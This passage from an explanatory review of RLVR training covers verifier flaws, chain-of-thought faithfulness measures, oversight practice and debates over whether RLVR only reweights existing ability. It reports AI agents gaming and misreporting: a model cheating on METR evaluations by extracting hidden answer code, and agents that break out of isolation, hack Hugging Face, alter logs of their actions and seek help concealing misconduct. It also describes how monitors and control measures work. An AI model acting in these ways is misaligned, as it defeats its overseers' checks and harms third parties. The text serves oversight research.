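The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions are held fixed, so shortcuts that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours shortcuts over correct responses, but it can also be negative. If it is negative enough to outweigh the second term, the share of shortcuts falls. The directions change as the model trains, so the condition can hold at one step and fail at a later one.

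Li and colleagues identify something that affects the outcome in practice, namely how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to others. Suppose a shortcut works on a share u of prompts, the policy's pass rate is V on every prompt, and the advantage is the reward minus V. On prompts that accept the shortcut, its advantage is 1 − V, and on the others it is −V. If the policy tries it equally often everywhere and all prompts influence one another equally, the average push is

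u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

With a pass rate of 60%, a shortcut that works on 80% of prompts has an average advantage of +0.2, and one that works on 10% has an average advantage of −0.5. Training reinforces a shortcut only if it succeeds more often than the current pass rate. That threshold rises as the policy improves, so training can first amplify a shortcut and later suppress it.

To test whether it matters how many problems share a wrong answer, researchers trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. Only the number of problems sharing a wrong answer varied, not the number of errors. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared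 one, the share ended at 16% on average, though it varied widely between runs and five of the ten finished below the starting level. Accuracy was 97% with separate wrong answers and 84% with a shared one.

At most learning rates, errors common to many problems ended up with a larger share than isolated ones, but the learning rate determined whether their share rose above its starting level. At a higher learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference.

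Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the main results. Rewriting the test works on every Countdown problem, and listing labels works on every train task, whereas the errors in Zhang's experiment were mostly tied to one problem. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. But neither Zhang nor Khalifa and colleagues varied how widely a shortcut applied, and their experiments differ in models and tasks. A toy model of multiplication can't rule out those differences as the explanation.

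Current evidence suggests that RLVR tolerates a good deal of random error, at least in some models. It can also amplify a shortcut until the shortcut replaces genuine solutions, if the shortcut works reliably across many prompts and the policy produces it often enough for rewards to accumulate.

### Finding and repairing errors

Developers can look for flaws in a verifier before training starts. Ray did this with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. He compared buggy verifiers with stricter versions on the same generated responses. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none of them.

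Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate in mathematics from 83% to 23%. For code, checking a function's return value instead of printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests eliminated the remaining false positives. Ray wrote the bugs himself and didn't train a language model, so the figures show that fuzzing can expose known types of error, but not how much it would improve a trained policy.

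Zhang's audit samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. This count predicted which problems would produce false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Only 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of the false rewards, so repairs could begin there. In this experiment, stronger tests made the training reward more accurate but barely improved held-out performance.

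Writing better tests is error-prone. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. A repair loop that checked its results by running the code fixed nine of 11 gameable tasks for $3.60 in total. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes another group that hardened the grading programs for agents that use tools, which cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate.

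The number of errors a repair removes is a poor guide to its value. In the multiplication experiment, repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to start with wrong answers that the model already repeats across prompts.

False negatives need different remedies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the verifier errs and adjusts the training updates to compensate. One version has a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate. When the researchers introduced false negatives that depended on an answer's format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi report that it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. No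 one has tested it against false positives that a policy can exploit.

Monitoring the reward during training won't reveal wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record looks the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong, because the verifier gives both the same reward. Developers therefore need an independent source of information about correctness. Moya and colleagues audit a sample of accepted responses and use the results to correct the training updates. In a test with a language model, this method reversed a decline in correctness that ordinary RLVR had caused.

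Checks with a perfect verifier may have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments with systematic errors, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one every ten steps meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

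## What changes for human oversight

People read very little of what a policy writes during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses in training, many of them thousands of tokens long. At one minute per response, one person would take about 88,000 hours to read them, or 44 years of full-time work. People therefore oversee training mostly by examining things such as the material the reward is based on, a sample of responses, or alerts from an automated monitor.

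### What people can inspect

With preference rewards, labelers read and compare whole responses. A labeler can reject a response for a fault nobody had thought to list, such as an invented source or a patronising tone. Developers can later look up which response each labeler chose, though usually not why.

The reward model is much harder to examine. It has millions or billions of parameters and returns a single number with no explanation. If it gives a bad response a high score, developers can't find the responsible parameter and correct it. They can collect more comparisons and retrain the model, but retraining also changes its scores for other responses in ways that are hard to predict.

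In RLVR, people can directly read the source of the reward, which consists of answer keys, tests and, for agents, environments (the files, tools and simulated computers that the policy works with). Developers can keep these under version control and rerun any version on saved responses. If a test suite accepts a sorting function that deletes duplicate entries, for example, a reviewer can find the gap, add a test with duplicates, and count how many saved programs lose their reward. An outside auditor with the same files could repeat the check and should get the same count.

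In RLVR, nobody has to judge a whole response at any stage, so a fault that the test writers didn't anticipate doesn't lower the policy's reward. Rajan's attacks on the hand-screened SWE-bench Verified showed that reviewers can miss gaps in a test suite even when they can read it. An overseer who moves from preferences to verifiers can trace exactly why a response earned its reward, but no longer has a labeler who might have noticed something unexpected.

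### What an outcome reward leaves unsupervised

Suppose a policy is trained to repair bugs, and the verifier only runs the project's tests at the end. If the tests pass, the policy earns the same reward whether it found the fault itself, copied a fix from a later version of the project, or deleted another user's files along the way. Training reinforces the steps the policy took as well as the result. In mathematics, a verifier that checks only the final answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised.

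Process supervision covers this gap by labelling or rewarding individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, compared it with outcome supervision on school-level problems before RLVR had a name. Both led to similar accuracy on final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. However, getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, either from people or from a reward model that imitated such feedback. In the paper's best results, 3.4% of solutions with correct final answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

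In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found that step labels could improve the answers too. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems and trained a reward model on them. When this model chose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers did. They used the model to select solutions, not to train a policy, so they didn't test how well step rewards hold up when a policy is trained on them.

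One reason to prefer outcome rewards is that they require less labeling. An answer key covers every response the policy writes to a problem, while a step label covers only one step of one response. Step labels also depend on a human or learned judge, who may accept a step because it sounds convincing. For agents, a step such as opening a file may be harmless or a violation depending on what the user has allowed, so the judge must check permissions as well as logic.

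### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Unsupervised reasoning would be less of a problem if the chain of thought reliably recorded how the model reached its answer, because an overseer could then read it whenever an answer looked doubtful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested two conditions that such a record would have to meet.

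The first is that the answer depends on the reasoning text. To measure this, the researchers take a finished response with T tokens of reasoning, keep only the first k, and force the model to answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after the full chain. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

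where the sum runs over every cut-off point from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed here between two yes-or-no distributions (the original answer or any other). It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a chain has 100 tokens, and the probability of the eventual answer is 10% up to token 80 and 90% from then on. With natural logarithms, the divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.37, so the CIR is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If the probability was 90% from the start, the CIR is 0, because the text made no difference. However, because the CIR is an average, it can be low even when part of the text mattered a great deal. A chain that reaches the answer in its first 10 tokens and spends the other 90 checking it gets a CIR of only 0.04.

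The other condition is that a reader can get the answer from the reasoning. To measure this sufficiency of reasoning (SR), software first deletes any statement of the answer from the chain. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the chain twice, with and without the question. SR is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative to an overseer than a high one.

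Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and calculations. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. The reasoning chains for these tasks often shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the question. In a parallel run with Llama-3.2-3B, the reasoning for one number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

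The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning was 18 points more accurate. So the reasoning tended to become empty where the model didn't need it. This is a milder problem than a model's real reasoning differing from what it writes, but an overseer who reads an empty chain still learns nothing about the answer.

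CIR and SR both rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that RLVR improves the reasoning when success depends on better intermediate steps. Since developers mostly use long chains of thought for difficult tasks, the failures on simple puzzles may make the problem look worse than it is in practice.

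### Two remedies

When the model's reasoning on a task was clear before training, it tended to stay clear, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between SR before and after training. The researchers therefore tried improving the model's reasoning before RLVR. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before.

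| Worked solutions before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the worked solutions, but reached 50–63% in the runs with more of them. Even two examples clearly raised SR. Part of that gain may be style, because the prompt asked o3-mini for steps a verifier could follow. But both measures kept rising during the RLVR that followed, so the outcome reward didn't undo what the model had learned from the examples.

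The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, so a correct response with sufficient reasoning earns 2 instead of 1. Adding either one raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A policy could game SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also applied a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. On tasks that the model almost never solved, the added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, since they contain no information about how to solve the task.

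These experiments used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and chains of at most 1,024 tokens. A high CIR means that the text affects the answer, and a high SR means that a reader can follow it to an answer. An overseer would most like to know whether the text leaves out anything that influenced the result, but a response could do so and still score well on both measures.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

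In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how these attempts were scored.

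| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left several of the longest tasks with no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A program that checks only results would come closest to the highest figure, because it can't distinguish a solved task from a successful cheat. The lowest figure required somebody to judge whether the model had done the task in each attempt, and RLVR leaves that kind of judgement out of training.

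METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misconduct was. If OpenAI can detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. By the same reasoning, a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might only have become better at avoiding detection. An outside evaluator can't tell whether this has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, but its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

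### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

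The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited this way. They didn't intend to include such programs, but it is often hard to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited at all.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found a way to produce flags without solving anything. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. The agents instead put great effort into finding out how the scorer worked and how to get past it.

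The attack grew out of that effort. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, more than to steal answers. The agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the shared search for cheats, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

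The case qualifies the claim that people can inspect environments, because developers can read every file in an evaluation and still be surprised by it. Here about a third of the tasks were impossible, and a shared server for installing software let supposedly isolated agents communicate. The chains of thought were more useful to the investigators. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, which let them reconstruct the agents' motives. Agents often tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed to make little effort to alter their reasoning.

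Even so, the transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors they were slow to notice and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Their account of the motive is the best available, but it relies on analysis from a model they didn't fully trust.

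### What the cases say about training

Both cases resemble the controlled experiments in which policies rewarded for passing a check learned to pass it in unintended ways. They don't establish that RLVR was the cause, because neither investigation compared the models with versions trained on different rewards. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

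Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that their investigation of the Hugging Face attack would not cover the behaviour's origins in training. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many took assignments from one another. The impossible tasks are another partial explanation. The attack took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents earned rewards in those training runs, which the investigators didn't examine, training could have reinforced the habit.

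Overseers also need to know whether cheating on tests leads to worse conduct elsewhere. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, models that had learned to rewrite tests used the same trick on other coding benchmarks. The Hugging Face agents did something far more serious when they broke into another company's systems, but the reasons in their chains of thought still concerned a score. That looks more like pursuing one aim by increasingly harmful means than a general turn towards misconduct.

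The evidence is mixed, though. The inclination to help other agents had no obvious connection with any agent's own score, and OpenAI's incident reports on GPT-5.6 Sol include attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. This affects what developers should do, because better scorers and solvable tasks would remove much of the reason for misconduct aimed at scores but do little about a broader tendency to deceive.

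### How laboratories grade and monitor

One common safeguard is to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that the reward depends on the answer or the result while monitors can still read the reasoning. Developers who rely on this monitoring have reason to be careful about rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning, because it can become less informative. METR lists OpenAI's choice not to train against the chain of thought among the practices it found reassuring. DeepSeek followed the safeguard only partly, because R1's safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the final text.

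This safeguard conflicts with some of the remedies for unsupervised reasoning. Process supervision and the SR reward both require a grader that reads the chain. The CIR reward uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a grader, but it still depends on the reasoning text. Fine-tuning on worked solutions before RLVR avoids the conflict, since the RLVR reward can still depend only on the outcome. It was also the remedy that raised accuracy in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that a few dozen worked solutions would have a similar effect on a frontier model.

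Monitoring has expanded quickly, largely in response to failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of the model's actions, before restoring limited access.

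OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Until then it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, the available reasoning and the sequence as a whole for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

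If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI also monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

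OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a training run spends 1,000 processor-hours generating responses, monitoring would add about 200. This reduces one advantage of verified rewards, which take little compute to calculate. Frontier developers who use a simple program to decide the reward still use learned judges to monitor how the policy earned it. These judges can make mistakes, as reward models do, but a policy has less opportunity to exploit them if their verdicts aren't used in the reward.

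Developers still use learned rewards at this stage, because a test suite can reward working code but can't cover every improper way of producing it. For reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models, OpenAI is improving reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks and environments. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions.

### Safety cases before training continues

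OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

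The proposal would make training subject to review. Developers have usually focused safety checks on the finished model before release, but the Hugging Face attack involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. For RLVR, a safety case could draw on the parts that people can read, such as the version history of the tests and audits of accepted responses. Evidence about what the policy does outside those tests would have to come from monitoring, so the safety case could be no more reliable than the monitors.

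By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It has concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, because neither alignment nor monitoring is yet reliable enough to replace containment. These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't include how often its monitors miss misconduct.

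OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models because, it says, monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

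## The view that training makes existing ability reliable

During RLVR, the policy learns only from its own responses, so it can't learn a solution it never samples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal version of this point, which states that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer. On this view, training selects solutions the base model writes occasionally and makes the policy write them most of the time.

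The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for the best paper award at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. On the project page, Yue and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might discover a solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but almost certainly won't discover one that it finds once in 10 billion. At that lower rate, even if all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses had addressed a single problem, the expected number of successes would be 0.0005.

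Programs that learn Go can start from random play and keep discovering new strategies. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues put the number of possibilities at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's responses. A language model can earn rewards in such a large space only because pretraining already makes it likely to produce sensible text. But pretraining also keeps the model close to the responses it already tends to produce, since very different responses are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

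### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came from an open project that had run GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets, rewarding only correct answers. The researchers tested each pair on six benchmarks, from school problems to AIME 2024. They added two models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model.

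All models sampled at temperature 0.6 from only the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability, and each response could run to 16,384 tokens. The base models received the same prompts as the trained ones, without worked examples. The models generated 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models improved faster with more samples and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, the specially trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points at one sample but fell behind with more.

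The curves also crossed for mathematics problems with images and for programming, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The programming result is important because a model can guess a numerical answer but will almost never pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and held out another 821. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty.

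| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems, from 26.1% to 42.5%, but by only 3.2 points on the held-out ones. Most of the late improvement was therefore specific to the problems the policy had trained on. Coverage, measured by pass@256, kept falling on both sets.

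The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three related methods by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. They treat the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper limit, so the gap measures how much existing ability training has yet to make reliable. On the held-out problems, the gap calculated from the published scores was 41 to 45 points for all six methods.

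The crossing occurred less consistently in this experiment than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 samples (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). One algorithm, Reinforce++, also stayed slightly ahead on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. These differences are small, but they show that RLVR doesn't have to narrow coverage.

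### Searching for solutions the base model lacked

Average scores could hide new abilities if a trained model solved some new problems but failed others it used to solve. Yue and colleagues therefore listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one new problem.

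Solving the same problem doesn't require the same reasoning, so the researchers also measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. Perplexity for a response of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(token t) )

where P is the probability that the base model gives to each token after the preceding text. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The base model's perplexity for the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses. In other words, the trained model wrote text that the base model found typical.

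This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a decisive step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, changing one token's probability from 1 to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The result makes a wholesale change in reasoning unlikely, at least for these two problems, but it doesn't rule out a few crucial choices that the base model would almost never make.

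The base model might also have reached some answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had a valid chain for five of six hard problems, and the trained model for four of six.

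These chains are hard to judge. One published example asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model gets a negative number, identifies the error, fails again and then reaches the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues present the response as correct, but its final attempt gives the sum of the ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two mistakes cancel. The method is sound, so the example still supports the claim that the base model can find the right approach to the problem.

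The AceReason-Nemotron paper challenged this view by reporting four AIME problems that its trained model solved and its base model failed to solve in 64 attempts. In response, Yue and colleagues sampled the base model more often. It solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

### Solutions gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit through the base model's support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. A policy can't sample a response outside this set, so it can't earn a reward for one. But a language model gives every possible token some positive probability, so this definition excludes almost nothing. The paper therefore also defines an empirical support, which contains only correct responses probable enough to appear in a realistic number of samples.

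The training objective gives a more precise reason to expect reweighting. If an optimizer could choose any distribution, the best balance between reward and KL penalty would be

π(response) = π_ref(response) × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of every correct response rises by the same factor. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time and e^(1/β) is 99. The success rate becomes 50%, and each correct response becomes 50 times as probable. A method that appeared in 2% of the correct responses still appears in 2% of them.

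Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can never fall under this ideal. Ideal training can even make a rare solution likely enough to find in a practical number of samples. Any measured loss of coverage must come from ways real training departs from the ideal, such as using small groups of samples and sharing parameters between problems.

To measure gains and losses, the study compared seven RLVR-trained models with their starting models. A problem counted as solved if at least one sampled response passed the verifier. Most models had 4,096 to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and fewer at other problems, while OLMo-2 had 256.

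| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| Nemotron-1, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR, 7B (problems with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

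Losses outnumber gains in every row, but both are small compared with the number of problems that each pair of models solves. ProRL has the worst result, a net loss of 127 problems out of 3,404.

Some changes will also be noise. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about one in 2,700. Two equally able models would therefore each solve a few very hard problems that the other missed, in roughly equal numbers. ProRL's 36 gains and 163 losses are much too uneven to be explained this way, but 16 gains and 23 losses could be. The first four models in the table had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 before RLVR, so their results concern what RLVR adds to a model that has already learned from a stronger one.

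Individual puzzles show the trade-off more clearly. On questions about family relationships, ProRL raised the success rate with one sample from 14% to 84%, but with 1,024 samples the starting model solved all of the questions and the trained model solved 88%. On other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead at every sample count tested, which supporters of the opposing view emphasise.

### Why variety shrinks

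Suppose a policy solves a problem with a common method 20% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time. A group of eight responses includes the rare method only 15% of the time. In most groups with a success, the update therefore strengthens only the common method and makes all other responses less likely, including those that use the rare method. This does no harm on this problem, because the common method works, but the same parameters produce the responses to other problems, some of which may be solvable only with the rare method.

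Wu and colleagues measured the variety of final answers with entropy, which is 0 when all 32 sampled answers to a problem are the same and 0.69 when they split evenly between two. Average entropy across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 1.30 to 0.66 with ProRL and from 1.61 to 0.61 with DAPO. Uncertainty about the next token rose for both models, so more varied wording didn't lead to more varied answers. Answer entropy can fall because a model gives the right answer more often, so a fall isn't necessarily a loss.

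Yue and colleagues restored some of the variety by raising the trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the difference. Increasing the group size from eight responses to 32 also improved pass@k slightly.

Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The usual penalty does little to protect rare solutions because it averages over the policy's own responses. If the policy drops a solution that the base model wrote 1% of the time, and the other responses keep their relative proportions, the divergence is only about 0.01. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also found that pass@k fell with this penalty, as it did with DAPO and with GRPO without a penalty. It proposes other measures of divergence that preserve variety better.

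According to *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers have mainly tried three remedies: rewarding higher entropy, optimizing pass@k directly, and changing the training data or settings. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues against applying the same entropy control to every problem, because the risk differs between problems. It uses the base model's success rate on each problem to decide how far the policy may move. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to continued training on problems that the policy already solves, and argues that a model can therefore gain new ability even as its pass@256 falls.

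### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains the student on a teacher's solutions, which raises the probability of the steps they contain, even steps the student would almost never take. RLVR can reinforce such a step only after the student samples it.

Yue and colleagues compared two models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained with RLVR, and the other was distilled by DeepSeek, which trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's, whereas the RLVR model's curve started above it but fell below it as k increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 supplied reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

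This comparison also shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in ability. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because distillation also gave the model information from a much larger teacher. A fairer test of RLVR would have to supply comparable new information in some other way.

Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, starting from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one sample (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.1%). The same reversal occurred on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, the two models tied with one sample, and DAPO solved one more of the 30 problems with 256. The narrowing on Minerva and MATH-500 is therefore not an inevitable result of further training.

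### Reasoning habits in base models

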